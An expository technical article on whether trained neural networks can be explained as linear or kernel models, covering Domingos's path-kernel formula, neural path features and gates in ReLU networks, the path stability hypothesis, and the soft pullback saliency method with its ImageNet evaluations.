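The second condition moves the error from the weights into the features. With two classes, the gradient of the correct class's log-probability is (1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between the two scores, where p is the probability of the correct class. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.99, 1 − p shrinks by a factor of 50, so an example that the network already classifies confidently has small features and contributes little. Every training example has the same constant weight for its own class, and everything else that distinguishes one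 example from another is in the kernel. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that the kernel contains nearly all the information the network uses.

One test of the construction used artificial data with 100 coordinates and three classes, and a ReLU network with one hidden layer. When the integral was approximated using 100 points along each training step, the kernel machine matched the network's outputs to within the computer's rounding error. For a convolutional network trained on MNIST, the match was poor using only the gradient at the start of each step, but accurate using 200 points per step.

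The construction takes a lot of computation and storage. Bell and colleagues had to save the network's parameters after every training step, reload each saved state, and compute a separate gradient for every training example. In *ExPLAIND*, Eichin, Du and colleagues (2025) extended the sum to AdamW, a variant of Adam that also shrinks the parameters at every step. The extended sum includes a term that belongs to no training example. Their method can give a separate score to each combination of training step, parameter, training example and output. A run of 1,000 steps with a million parameters, 60,000 examples and ten outputs would produce 600 trillion scores, so in practice they add many of them together before storing anything.

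The kernel is also not unique. Bell and colleagues point out that the path between two parameter settings need not be straight, and that changing one parameter at a time also gives a kernel machine with the same outputs. But the credit given to each training example can depend on the path. Along the straight path in the single-step example, each training example gets credit for 1.5 of the output's rise of 3. If a moves first, the output rises by 1 while b is still 1, and then by 2 when b moves, so the first example gets 1 and the second gets 2. Both divisions match the network's outputs, so matching them cannot show which division is right.

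### The output as its own feature

An exact linear description can be worthless. Any trained network is linear in a single feature, its own output φ(x) = f(x; θ_T), with a weight of 1. It is also a kernel machine with the kernel K(x, x′) = f(x)f(x′), because

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ f(xᵢ) f(x)

for any weights that satisfy Σᵢ aᵢf(xᵢ) = 1. In the two-parameter model, the trained outputs on both training inputs are 2, so the weights (½, 0), (0, ½) and (5, −4.5) all work. For the new input with output 4, the first choice gives all the credit to the first example, the second gives it all to the second example, and the third gives them 40 and −36. Nothing has been explained.

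Less obvious versions of this appear in the literature. Courtois and colleagues showed that any network with a linear last layer is linear in its gradient features, as are ReLU networks without biases. They then trained a network to separate points on a circle from points in a smaller disc inside it, and a linear classifier on the gradient features separated the two classes perfectly. Guo and colleagues ran a similar test and took its success as evidence that training had organised the features to suit the task. But if a network with a linear last layer classifies its data correctly, such a linear classifier must exist, so the test provides no information beyond the network's accuracy.

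The path formula also holds for every network, so it cannot by itself explain why networks behave differently. Domingos's conclusion suggests that networks should fail on inputs unlike their training data. To test this, Courtois and colleagues trained a network to fill in a shape from its outline. Its output overlapped the correct shapes by 99.8 per cent, but by only 51 per cent for one much more intricate outline, and they took this as support for his view. In a simpler version of the task, the input was a sequence of zeros and ones, and the network had to report at each position whether the number of ones so far was odd. One specially designed network learned the exact rule. After training on sequences with 10 ones, it made errors of only about 10⁻⁷ on sequences with 20. With extra layers, the errors rose to about 10⁻². Both networks can be written as a sum over training examples, so that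 fact cannot explain why one extrapolated so much better.

### Four conditions for an explanation

The one-feature description reproduces every output but doesn't explain them, because the feature's value is already the output. It also doesn't show how the model learned, since all the learning took place inside the feature while its weight stayed at 1. And it is wrong about what would happen with other training data. If we remove the first example from the two-parameter model's training data and refit the weight, the second example still requires a weight of 1, so the predicted output at (0, 0, 1) stays at 4. Retraining the model itself leaves a at 1 and gives an output of 2.

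A linear description that supports an explanation should therefore meet four conditions:

1. Its feature map is fixed. The same map applies to every input, and the training it describes changes only the weights.
2. It predicts the network's outputs on new inputs.
3. It responds as the network does when someone changes the training data, the input or a component of the network.
4. People can understand its features.

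Each condition can fail while the others hold. The first fails if we describe the two-parameter model by its gradient features at each moment, x₁ + bx₃ and x₂ + ax₃. Updating these features after every small step reproduces training exactly, so the description gives the right output for any input and the right result after any change to the data. The features are also easy to read. But they change with a and b, so finding the effect of removing an example requires running the training again, whereas with the features x and x² one could solve a fixed set of equations.

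A model that computes wx + 10 illustrates the second condition. Suppose training adjusts only w, and someone describes the model as wx, with the same w. Any change to the data, the input or w changes both outputs by the same amount, but the description's output is always 10 too low. Kernel regression that leaves out a network's initial output can be off in a similar way, although that initial output usually varies with the input.

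Suppose a data set records every temperature twice, as readings x₁ and x₂ from two thermometers side by side. A network computes 2x₁, but we describe it as computing 2x₂. This description uses one fixed, familiar feature and predicts the network's output on every new record as long as both thermometers work. If the first thermometer breaks, the network's output changes, and the description, which depends only on the second thermometer, no longer predicts it. Accuracy on new inputs of the usual kind therefore does not establish the third condition.

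For the fourth, take an image classifier whose 10,000 hidden units have fixed random weights, so training adjusts only the output weights. This network really is a linear model in a fixed feature space, and one can calculate exactly how removing an example would change it. But each feature is a random mixture of all the pixels, so a large weight on one means nothing to a person.

Someone who only wants to attribute predictions to training examples may not need to understand the individual features, provided the similarity they define makes sense. The Gaussian kernel, for example, has infinitely many features but simply measures how close two inputs are. The NTK of a trained network can be harder to interpret. Courtois and colleagues trained a small network on sequences with exactly two ones to say whether the middle position lay between them. The kernel rated two sequences as most similar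 when they had a one in exactly one shared position. Beyond this, Courtois and colleagues found it very hard to tell from the kernel how the network separated the classes.

Guo and colleagues ran an experiment on data shaped like a circle around a disc. Most of a point's 100 nearest neighbours under the trained kernel shared its label, whereas its nearest neighbours in the plane had mixed labels. A kernel that groups inputs by label is close to the one-feature kernel f(x)f(x′), which depends only on the model's outputs for the two inputs.

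The path formula fails the first condition because its kernel changes throughout training. It meets the second only because computing its terms for a new input requires running the network on that input at every stage of training. Other exact rewritings, such as writing a ReLU network as a sum over its paths, have to meet the same four conditions.

The formula fails the third condition even in the two-parameter model. The formula credits each training example with 1.5, but removing either one lowers the output from 4 to 2. The two reductions add up to 4, more than the total rise of 3, because the output is a product and each example's effect depends on the other. Eichin and colleagues tested their version of the formula on a network trained on two classes of CIFAR photographs. They retrained the network on random halves of the data, and the correlation between the new outputs and the predictions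 from their scores was 0.06. Two established attribution methods, TracIn and TRAK, each reached 0.05, so the low correlation may partly reflect the test's difficulty.

### The case for an exact sum without a fixed kernel

Eichin and colleagues reply that retraining measures how the data affects an average training run, while their scores describe what happened in one particular run. A bank statement is useful in the same way because it lists the payments that produced a balance, even though it does not predict what the balance would have been without one of them. On this view a fixed kernel is unnecessary, and *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) gives up the reduction to a single kernel to use the exact sum under weaker conditions.

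Some findings support this view. In Bell and colleagues' kernel on the artificial data, a few training examples near class boundaries counted for more than others of the same class. Late in training, only the examples that the network still got wrong continued to change it. The sum over training steps reflects this, but a kernel taken only from the end of training would not.

Eichin and colleagues applied their scores to grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and generalises only much later. They trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113. It had nearly perfect training accuracy by about step 800, but reached 100 per cent on new sums only at step 1,939. When they added up the scores by layer, the output layer dominated during memorisation, then the middle layers became important, and finally the input embeddings did. This suggested that the middle layers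 had built a general representation of the sums, and that the outer layers then adapted to it.

They tested this idea by copying the attention layer and the first linear layer of the trained network into a new network with otherwise random weights. The new network generalised within 200 steps and skipped the memorisation phase. The exact sum had helped them decide where to look, but the causal evidence came from this experiment. Eichin and colleagues say that their method is not designed to provide causal explanations.

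The scores worked better for components than for training data. Eichin and colleagues ranked the parameters of a convolutional network by score and set between 70 and 99 per cent of them to zero, leaving the output layer unchanged. The reduced network was about as accurate as one produced by an older pruning method that retrains the network repeatedly, and its outputs were closer to the original network's. An exact sum can therefore meet part of the third condition, for changes to a network's parameters, and still be a poor predictor of the effects of different training data.

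The largest test used EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Eichin and colleagues had 37 saved versions of the model but no record of the individual steps between them, so they simulated one training step from each version with a newly sampled batch of text. Their scores reproduced the resulting changes in loss with an average error more than 10,000 times smaller than the average change, which was about −0.0006. Until about step 60,000, the improvement came mainly from the layers that process each word separately, and after that the attention layers contributed more. They hypothesize that the model first built up representations and then learned to combine them across the text. The sum is exact only for the 37 simulated steps, which were not part of the training that produced the model.

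## ReLU networks as linear models over paths

Domingos's formula requires the whole history of training, but a ReLU network also has an exact linear form that requires only its current weights. Each feature in this form is a path from one input coordinate to the output through one unit in each hidden layer. The path features depend on which units are on, and training can change that, so the linear form is most useful for explanation if these states settle during training.

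### Gates and paths

A ReLU unit in effect multiplies its input z by a gate, which is 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A trained network uses the same weights for every input, but its gates depend on the input.

Take a network with two hidden layers and no biases. Let A and B be the weights leading into the first and second hidden layers, c the output weights, and gⱼ and hₖ the gates in the two layers. The output is

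f(x) = Σₖ cₖ hₖ Σⱼ Bₖⱼ gⱼ Σᵢ Aⱼᵢ xᵢ

Multiplying out the sums gives one term for every choice of an input coordinate i, a first-layer unit j and a second-layer unit k:

f(x) = Σᵢ,ⱼ,ₖ (xᵢ gⱼ hₖ) × (Aⱼᵢ Bₖⱼ cₖ)

Each choice of i, j and k is a path. The first bracket is the path feature, the input coordinate times the gates along the path. The second is the path value, the product of the weights along the path. Every further layer adds one more sum, one more gate and one more weight, so the same expansion works at any depth. If φ(x) is the list of path features and v the list of path values, then

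f(x) = ⟨φ(x), v⟩

A path feature is zero unless every gate on the path is on. Biases fit this form as extra paths that start from a constant input of 1.

Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020) used this form in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* to separate the information stored in a network's gates from the information stored in its weights. One of their networks had 784 input coordinates and four hidden layers of 128 units, so about 210 billion paths led to each output. The network had only about 150,000 weights, so its path values could not vary independently. The weights also determine the gates, so training changes the features and their coefficients together.

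### A network with four paths

The network

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

computes the distance between two numbers. It has two input coordinates and two hidden units, and so four paths.

| Path | Value | Feature at (3, 1) | Feature at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ through the first unit | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| x₂ through the first unit | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₁ through the second unit | −1 | 0 | 1 |
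| x₂ through the second unit | 1 | 0 | 3 |

At (3, 1), only the first unit is on, and the output is 3 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 2. At (1, 3), only the second unit is on, and the output is 1 × (−1) + 3 × 1 = 2.

The neural path kernel is the inner product of two inputs' path features. It is 0 between (3, 1) and (1, 3) because no path is on for both inputs. Their ordinary inner product is 6, and the network gives them the same output. The NTK between them is also 0, since their outputs depend on different weights.

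### The neural path kernel

Lakshminarayanan and Singh proved that the path kernel is a product of two simpler similarities:

H(x, x′) = ⟨x, x′⟩ × Λ(x, x′)

Here Λ(x, x′) is the number of paths from any one input coordinate to the output that are on for both x and x′. This number is the same for every coordinate, because in a fully connected network each coordinate connects to every first-layer unit. In the four-path network, the inputs (3, 1) and (4, 1) both switch on only the first unit, so Λ = 1 and the kernel is 3 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 13.

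A path is on for both inputs only if every gate along it is on for both. In a fully connected network, Λ is therefore the product, over the hidden layers, of the number of units that are on for both inputs. If two inputs each switch on a random half of the units, they share about half of their active units in each layer. They therefore share about half of their active paths in a network with one hidden layer, but less than one per cent in a network with seven hidden layers.

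This can make training easier, as Lakshminarayanan and Singh showed by training networks with fixed random gates to memorise 200 random numbers. With one hidden layer, the expected kernel matrix, scaled to have ones on the diagonal, has eigenvalues of 100.5 and 0.5, a ratio of 201. With seven hidden layers, the ratio is 2.6, so gradient descent can remove all parts of the error at similar speeds. In their experiments, extra depth helped at first, but networks with 25 units per layer trained more slowly beyond seven hidden layers, because the actual kernel differed more from its expected value.

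### What fixed gates imply about training

Between flips of the gates, the NTK depends on the path features and on how the weights affect the path values:

K(x, x′) = φ(x)ᵀ V φ(x′)

The entry of V for two paths is the inner product of the gradients of their values. In the four-path network, each path value is a product of two weights. The two paths through the first unit share an output weight, which makes the corresponding part of V

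2 −1
−1 2

The NTK between (3, 1) and (4, 1) is then 19, and the path kernel is 13. Between (3, 1) and itself, the NTK is 14 and the path kernel is 10. The two kernels are therefore not proportional in this network.

They become proportional in an infinitely wide network whose gates are fixed and whose weights start out random and independent of the gates. Lakshminarayanan and Singh set each weight to σ or −σ with equal probability. For two different paths, the inner product of the gradients is then zero on average, because positive and negative terms cancel. For a path with itself, it is always Lσ^(2(L−1)), where L is the number of weights on the path. The NTK at the start of training therefore approaches

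K(x, x′) = Lσ^(2(L−1)) H(x, x′)

as the width grows. Results on lazy training then imply that the network trains like a kernel machine with the path kernel.

At finite width, fixed gates are not enough. Consider a single hidden unit,

f(x) = a · ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

with all three weights starting at 1. Train it on the input (1, 0) with the right answer 4. Under gradient flow, a and w₁ both rise to 2, and w₂ stays at 1. The unit remains on throughout for both (1, 0) and (0, 1), yet the output at (0, 1) rises from 1 to 2. The path kernel between the two inputs is 0, so kernel regression that started from the same outputs would have left it at 1. The prediction changes because both paths use the weight a.

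The linear networks that Atanasov and colleagues analysed are an extreme case because all their gates are always on. Their path features therefore never change, but training still reshapes their NTK. If a network's gates stopped changing, its feature map would be fixed, but its path values would still not follow the simple rule that a kernel machine's weights follow.

### Separating the gates from the weights

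Lakshminarayanan and Singh tested what the gates contribute by building a model from two networks of the same shape. The feature network computes gates from the input in the usual way, and the value network has its own weights but uses the feature network's gates. This let them freeze the gates and train only the value network's weights.

They also trained both networks together, using soft gates that rise smoothly from 0 to 1. An ordinary gate has zero slope everywhere except at its jump from 0 to 1, where the slope is undefined, so gradients cannot pass through it to the feature network. In an ordinary ReLU network, the gates change during training only because the weights that carry the signal also determine which units are on.

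The table gives test accuracies after training with Adam. One convolutional network averaged its final features over all positions in the image before classifying it.

| Gates | MNIST, fully connected | CIFAR-10, convolutional | CIFAR-10, convolutional with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, from random weights | 96.0% | 64.9% | 67.1% |
| Soft, learned in the feature network | 98.2% | 69.5% | 77.1% |
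| Fixed, from a trained network | 97.8% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| Ordinary ReLU network | 98.1% | 72.4% | 80.3% |

A network given the gates of a trained network and new random weights learned the task almost as well as the original. Lakshminarayanan and Singh concluded that nearly all the useful information is in the gates. The gates also explained why the infinite-width kernel of Arora and colleagues, which reached 77.4 per cent accuracy, did better than the finite network with random gates but worse than the one with learned gates.

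However, computing the gates for a new image requires running the trained feature network, so the predictions still depend heavily on its weights. Lakshminarayanan and Singh cite Srivastava and colleagues, who found that images of the same class activate more similar sets of units than images of different classes. The gates therefore already partly separate the classes before the value network uses them.

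Lakshminarayanan and Singh also tested when the gates become useful. They trained the convolutional network with averaging for 60 epochs and saved it every ten epochs. They then froze the gates from each saved network and trained new weights with them. Gates from epoch 10 gave 72 per cent accuracy, compared with 67.1 per cent for random gates. Accuracy rose with every later save and reached 79.4 per cent with the gates from epoch 60. In a separate experiment on two classes of handwritten digits, they found that the path kernel became better aligned with the labels as training went on. They concluded that networks keep learning their gates throughout training.

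### The path stability hypothesis

Satkiewicz proposed instead that a network's active paths largely settle early. This path stability hypothesis appeared in September 2025 in the fourth version of a paper now called *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025). It makes three claims:

1. Early in training, a fixed path pattern forms, which specifies the active paths for each input.
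2. The network's actual gates stay close to this pattern for the rest of training.
3. The network's outputs correlate with those of the kernel machine that the fixed pattern defines.

If all this were true, it would supply the fixed feature map that an explanation needs, and Satkiewicz based his explanation method on it.

One of his motives was pruning. Developers can often delete most of a trained network's weights with little loss of accuracy, which suggests that a small share of the paths accounts for most of its performance. Another was research on lottery tickets, small subnetworks that learn roughly as well as the full network when trained alone from their original random weights. A useful set of paths may therefore exist from the start. But both findings are about which weights a network needs, and the inputs that switch on each remaining unit could still change during training.

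Satkiewicz also cited the gate experiments of Lakshminarayanan and Singh. These support the idea that a fixed set of gates can be enough to learn a task well, if the gates come from late in training. But they are evidence against the word "early", because the first ten epochs, a sixth of the training, brought only about 40 per cent of the improvement from random gates to final ones. The later improvement did not come from lowering the learning rate, which was constant.

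This result doesn't rule out every version of the hypothesis. Accuracy with frozen gates is an indirect measure, since a few late flips could matter a great deal for the task. "Early" could also mean later than epoch 10. Epoch 10 of 60 is near the start of the range in which Fort and colleagues could switch to a linearised network with little loss of accuracy.

Satkiewicz and colleagues called this part of their argument exploratory. Their experiments produced images from trained networks and did not track how the gates changed during training. In the current version, they instead motivate the explanation method as averaging over small changes to the input, and mention the flow of features through paths as a topic for future work.

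### Small changes in gates, large changes in paths

The hypothesis is a strong assumption for deep networks, because a path is active only if all its gates are on. If two gate patterns for a fully connected network share a fraction q of their active units in each of h hidden layers, they share a fraction q^h of their active paths. The patterns may belong to two different inputs, or to one input at two moments of training.

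| Share of active units in common, per layer | Share of paths, 10 hidden layers | Share of paths, 50 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.005 |

In a network with 50 hidden layers, two activation patterns must share 99.8 per cent of their active units in each layer to share 90 per cent of their active paths. The set of active paths can therefore change almost entirely even when the gates in each layer look stable.

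But counting paths can exaggerate how much the network has changed. In the four-path network, the inputs (2.01, 2) and (2, 2.01) are almost identical, and the output is 0.01 for both. Yet they have no active path in common, so their path kernel is 0. At (2.01, 2), the two active paths contribute 2.01 and −2, which nearly cancel. In general, a unit whose input is close to zero can switch on or off with little effect on the output, even in a deep network where many paths run through it.

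The network's outputs could therefore still match those of a kernel machine with a fixed path pattern even if most of the paths had changed. In that case, the match in outputs would be the evidence for the hypothesis. It would have to be tested separately, because the number of gates that agree doesn't show whether the ones that differ matter.

### Gate patterns during training

Hartmann, Franzen and Brodehl (2021), in *Studying the Evolution of Neural Activation Patterns During Training*, tracked the gates of 20-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. At each position in an image, they recorded which of a layer's units were on. They counted how often each pattern occurred in the whole training set and compared these counts with those at the end of training. A similarity of 100 per cent means that each pattern occurred as often as it did at the end of training.

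| Part of the network | Similarity to the end of training, before the learning rate fell | Shortly after it fell |
|---|---|---|
| First block | about 50%, within a few epochs | 97% |
| Second block | 17% | 60% |
| Last layer | 6–7% | 30% |

These figures are for a network without skip connections, whose learning rate fell by a factor of ten halfway through training. The first block took on many of its final patterns early, but the last layer's similarity was 5 to 6 per cent before training and barely rose in the first half.

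The measure is strict, because flipping a single gate changes the pattern. The last layer has 64 units at each position. If each of its gates independently had a 96 per cent chance of being in its final state, only 7 per cent of the patterns would match completely. The first block has 16 units per position and the second has 32, so the same rate of flips would lower the similarity more in the later layers. But the measure can also miss changes, since two images could exchange patterns without affecting the counts.

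The sudden rise when the learning rate fell suggests that some of the earlier flips were noise from large training steps. Hartmann and colleagues also trained networks with a learning rate that repeatedly rose and fell, and the similarity was higher whenever the rate was lower. So the training schedule partly determines when the gates settle. This is a problem for the hypothesis, which places the fixed pattern early in training, when learning rates are often still high.

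More recent measurements seem more favorable to it. Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *Regime Change Hypothesis*, compared how quickly gate flips and weight updates decrease in 18 combinations of network and data set, including transformers with ReLU units. After each training batch, they counted the gates that had flipped since the previous batch on a fixed set of validation examples. They then rescaled the curves of flips and weight updates to a common range and took the average height of each.

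Across the 18 cases, the ratio of the average height for weight updates to that for gate flips had a mean of 3.85 and a median of about 2.7. It was below 1 only for a fully connected network on MNIST, at 0.71. It was 12 for the language model GPT-2 and 1.12 for a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. Pérez-Corral and colleagues describe the averages as measures of relative cumulative change, not of when the gates stabilise, so these are not ratios of times.

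The choice of optimiser may explain some of the largest ratios. GPT-2 was trained with AdamW at a constant learning rate, and its weight updates hardly shrank. Adam and its variants can keep taking steps of similar size even when the gradients are small.

The gates can also move far from a fixed pattern even if few of them flip at a time. If 0.01 per cent of the gates flipped permanently after each batch, a different set each time, half of them would have changed after 5,000 batches. Testing the hypothesis would require comparing each input's gates with one fixed pattern throughout training, and the network's outputs with those of the corresponding kernel machine. Neither Hartmann and colleagues nor Pérez-Corral and colleagues did this.

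Studies of smaller networks suggest that part of the structure forms early while other parts keep changing. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) grouped gating patterns sampled at various stages of a small ReLU network's training and found a common pathway that emerged early. *Topological Signatures of ReLU Neural Network Activation Patterns* (2025) counted the regions into which a network's gates divide the input space. The count tended to fall during training but fluctuated, and the regions reorganised after large spikes in the loss.

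A network can also settle on a classifier while some of its gates keep flipping. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, analysed

f(x) = ReLU(wx + b) + ReLU(−wx + b) + c

which has a single input x and is a close relative of the four-path network. They trained w, b and c to give a positive output at x = −1 and x = 1 and a negative output at x = 0. Every network of this form that classifies all three points correctly has |w| > |b|. In that region, exactly one unit is on at −1 and the other at 1. At x = 0 both units receive the input b, so both are on if b is positive and both are off otherwise.

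Nguyen and colleagues proved that if training with a constant learning rate ε stays in this region, b approaches zero and the output after t steps approaches

(2|x| − 1) log(εt) + (1 − |x|) log 3

for x between −1 and 1. In their experiments, b fluctuated around zero, so the gates at x = 0 kept switching. Each switch mattered less and less, because the two units together contribute at most 2b there. Training can also reach a region where b ≤ −|w|. Both units are then off at all three points and stay off for good, and the network never learns to classify the points. Its gates are perfectly stable.

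## Carrying the linear model back to the input

A deep ReLU network has too many path features to read. But every path starts at one input coordinate, so adding up the active paths that start at a pixel gives one coefficient for that pixel. With the gates held at their current values, this coefficient is the slope of the output with respect to the pixel.

### Input gradients and why they look noisy

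The input gradient ∇ₓf(x) is the list of these slopes, one for each input coordinate. In a ReLU network without biases, it satisfies

f(x) = ⟨∇ₓf(x), x⟩

so multiplying each slope by its input value splits the output exactly. An image that shows how much each pixel matters, for example by the size of its slope, is called a saliency map. For photographs, saliency maps made from gradients usually look like scattered speckle.

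Satkiewicz blames the hard gates. Suppose a and b are two almost identical images, and one unit is on for a but off for b. The output is continuous, so it is nearly the same for both, and therefore

⟨∇ₓf(a) − ∇ₓf(b), a⟩ ≈ 0

This only requires the difference between the two gradients to be nearly at right angles to the image. The difference can still be very large, and ordinary training does little to limit it. In the four-path network

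f(x) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

the gradient is (1, −1) at (1.01, 1) and (−1, 1) at (1, 1.01), although the output is 0.01 at both points. On this account, units that are barely on add irrelevant directions to the gradient, and important units that are barely off add nothing.

By contrast, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that the speckle accurately reflects a function that changes sharply from one image to the next. If so, a method that removes the speckle also removes information about the network.

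### A softer backward pass

Satkiewicz's method changes only how the gradient is computed:

1. Run the network on the image as usual, and record the input z of every ReLU unit.
2. Start from the score of the class in question and work back through the layers, as for an ordinary gradient.
3. At each ReLU unit, multiply by sigmoid(z/0.3) instead of the gate's value of 0 or 1. Here sigmoid(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)).
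4. Read off the numbers that arrive at the pixels.

A unit passes back 97 per cent of the signal when z = 1, half when z = 0, and 3 per cent when z = −1. In max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest of several values, the backward pass similarly spreads the signal over all the values, with more going to the larger ones. The network's prediction does not change. Satkiewicz first called the result an excitation pullback, but calls it a soft pullback in the current version of the paper.

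At the input (1.1, 1.0), the two units of the four-path network receive 0.1 and −0.1. The first unit contributes its gate times (1, −1), and the second contributes its gate times (−1, 1).

| Backward pass | First gate | Second gate | Result | Product with the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 1 | 0 | (1, −1) | 0.1 |
| Soft pullback | 0.583 | 0.417 | 0.165 × (1, −1) | 0.0165 |

The output is 0.1, so the soft pullback does not split the output into shares. The soft pullback has the same direction as the gradient but only a sixth of its length. At (3, 1), which is further from where the gates switch, it has 99.7 per cent of the gradient's length. As x₁ − x₂ passes through zero, the gradient reverses abruptly, while the soft pullback shrinks smoothly to zero and then grows again.

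In a network with one hidden layer, the soft pullback is the exact gradient of the same network with 0.3 log(1 + exp(z/0.3)) in place of each ReLU. In a deeper network, the soft pullback may not be the gradient of any function, because the values of z still come from the original forward pass.

The soft pullback also depends on how the network's weights are scaled. Dividing both hidden units' input weights by ten and multiplying their output weights by ten leaves the function and its gradient unchanged, but shrinks the soft pullback at (1.1, 1.0) from 0.165 × (1, −1) to 0.017 × (1, −1). Rescaling only some units can also change its direction. Satkiewicz used the same gate for every unit and attributed its success to batch normalisation, which puts the inputs of different units on similar scales. He expected gates tuned to individual units to give better results.

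The evidence in 2025 consisted of pictures. Satkiewicz took photographs from five classes and three pretrained networks, and changed each photograph in steps along the soft pullback towards a chosen class. The total change had a length of at most 100. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels with colour values from −1 to 1, that is a typical change of 0.26 per value, or 13 per cent of the range. The changes looked like recognisable parts of the chosen class, whereas ordinary gradients produced barely discernible changes. The temperature was 0.3, and values between about 0.15 and 0.5 gave similar pictures. Pictures of this quality were harder to obtain with a newer set of weights for ResNet50, one of the three networks.

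### The argument from a hidden kernel machine

Pictures can be recognisable even if the network does not use what they depict. *Tapping into the Black Box* (Satkiewicz, 2025) argued in its first version that ReLU networks learn an implicit linear model, and that the modified backward pass approximately carries that model's decision boundary back to the input. By September 2025, the argument depended on the path stability hypothesis, which Satkiewicz did not test directly.

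Here π(x) is the fixed pattern of active paths, and f_π is the kernel machine it defines. Besides the claims about stable paths and correlated outputs, the hypothesis includes the claim that multiplying the soft gates along each path gives numbers approximately proportional to π(x). If so, the soft pullback points in nearly the same direction as the gradient of f_π. Satkiewicz concluded that the soft pullback might describe the network's decision more faithfully than the ordinary gradient does.

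Correlated outputs would not be enough, because two functions can have almost the same outputs and very different slopes. For x between 0 and 1, the functions x and x + 0.01 sin(1000x) have a correlation of 0.9997, but the slope of the first is always 1, while that of the second swings between −9 and 11. Satkiewicz could reply that the swings are noise that an explanation should leave out. That is reasonable for predicting the effect of changing x by 0.1, but the swings matter most when the change is 0.001. The correlation between outputs gives no basis for choosing which size of change an explanation should describe.

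The hypothesis also counts a correlation as high if it exceeds a threshold that may be as low as 0.5, a level that leaves three quarters of the variance unexplained. It concerns outputs on the training images, whereas an explanation should show how the output would change if the image were different.

The claim about soft gates conflicts with the reason for introducing π in the first place. Take two hidden layers with two units each. The products of their gates form a table with one entry per path, and such a table always has rank 1, meaning that each row is a multiple of the same row. Satkiewicz thought it naive to expect tables this simple to stay fixed during training, and proposed that a pattern of higher rank does. The simplest example has two active paths that share no unit:

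1 0
0 1

Hard gates cannot produce this table. Switching on both active paths requires all four units to be on, which also switches on the other two paths. Soft gates have the same limitation, because each entry in their table is also a product of one number per unit on the path. The cosine similarity between any such table and this one is at most 0.71, where 1 would mean that they are proportional. With N separate paths through N units per layer, the limit is 1/√N. Soft gates can therefore match π closely only if π is close to rank 1.

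Even a close match between the paths does not guarantee a similar gradient, because large contributions can cancel. If two units contribute 100 and −99 to a pixel's coefficient, the total is 1. Lowering the first unit's gate from 1 to 0.98 changes the total to −1.

Satkiewicz acknowledged another problem, which is that the soft pullbacks might not classify an image the same way the network does. Each class has its own soft pullback, and one could classify an image by taking the product of each pullback with the image and choosing the class with the largest result. If this differs from the network's answer, a user could be reading an explanation of "dog" from a model that would have classified the image as "cat".

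### The argument from input-dependent linear maps

The version of November 2026, *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, moves the kernel machine to an appendix, as a hypothesis for future work. Its main argument starts from the linear map that a network applies to its current input. Leaving out biases, the network's scores are

f(x) = A(x)x

where the matrix A(x) is the product of all the weight matrices and gates. If u selects one class, A(x)ᵀu is the pullback of that class's score to the pixels. This holds for any input and assumes nothing about training. It also extends to networks without ReLU units, as long as each layer multiplies its input by something that may itself depend on the input.

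The matrix A(x) changes with x, so A(x) alone does not determine how the output responds to a change in the input. For example, many transformers use GELU units, which multiply z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. At z = −1, this factor is 0.16, so the pullback treats the unit as if raising z would raise its output. The actual slope there is −0.08, because the factor also changes with z, and the pullback ignores that change.

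For ReLU units, Satkiewicz and colleagues now use the soft gate Φ(z/0.6), which is the probability that the unit would be on with normal noise of standard deviation 0.6 added to its input. They justify the method as averaging over small changes to the image, and it does exactly that in the four-path network. At (1.1, 1.0) the new gates give 0.132 × (1, −1), which is also the average gradient if each coordinate receives normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.42.

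In deeper networks the two averages can differ, because the method averages each gate separately. Suppose that small changes to an image switch two successive gates on and off, with each on half the time. If the gates switch together, a path through both is open half the time. If one is on only when the other is off, the path is never open. The method multiplies the two gates' averages and gets a quarter in both cases.

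Satkiewicz and colleagues also apply the method to transformers, where they hold the attention weights fixed and pass the signal back only through the values being averaged. The explanation therefore leaves out how changing part of an image would change those weights. At their default settings for transformers, the GELU factors and attention weights are the same in both passes, so nothing is softened and the method differs from the gradient only in what it holds fixed.

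### Results on ImageNet

Satkiewicz and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and VGG11, and a vision transformer called PVT. They compared four methods based on soft pullbacks with the same methods based on ordinary gradients. Besides the plain maps, these were a five-step ascent, whose explanation is the total change to the image, an average over noisy copies of the image, and an average over noise in both the image and the weights. They scored each method on five measures:

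- **Infidelity** is the average squared error when the map predicts how replacing square patches with random values changes the score.
- **Focus** is the share of positive attribution that falls on images of the right class in a mosaic of several photographs.
- **Maximum sensitivity** is the largest relative change in the map after a small change to the image.
- **Faithfulness correlation** relates the attribution of a set of patches to the change in score when they turn grey.
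- **Monotonicity correlation** relates the attribution of a group of pixels to how much random changes to them disturb the score.

Across three networks, four methods and five measures, soft pullbacks did better in 46 of the 60 comparisons and worse in seven. In the other seven, the 95 per cent confidence interval included zero.

| Measure | Better | Worse | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | 12 | 0 | 0 |
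| Focus | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum sensitivity | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Monotonicity correlation | 5 | 5 | 2 |

The intervals are not corrected for the number of comparisons. If there were no real differences, about three of the 60 comparisons would appear significant by chance, so the lack of correction cannot account for the 46 improvements.

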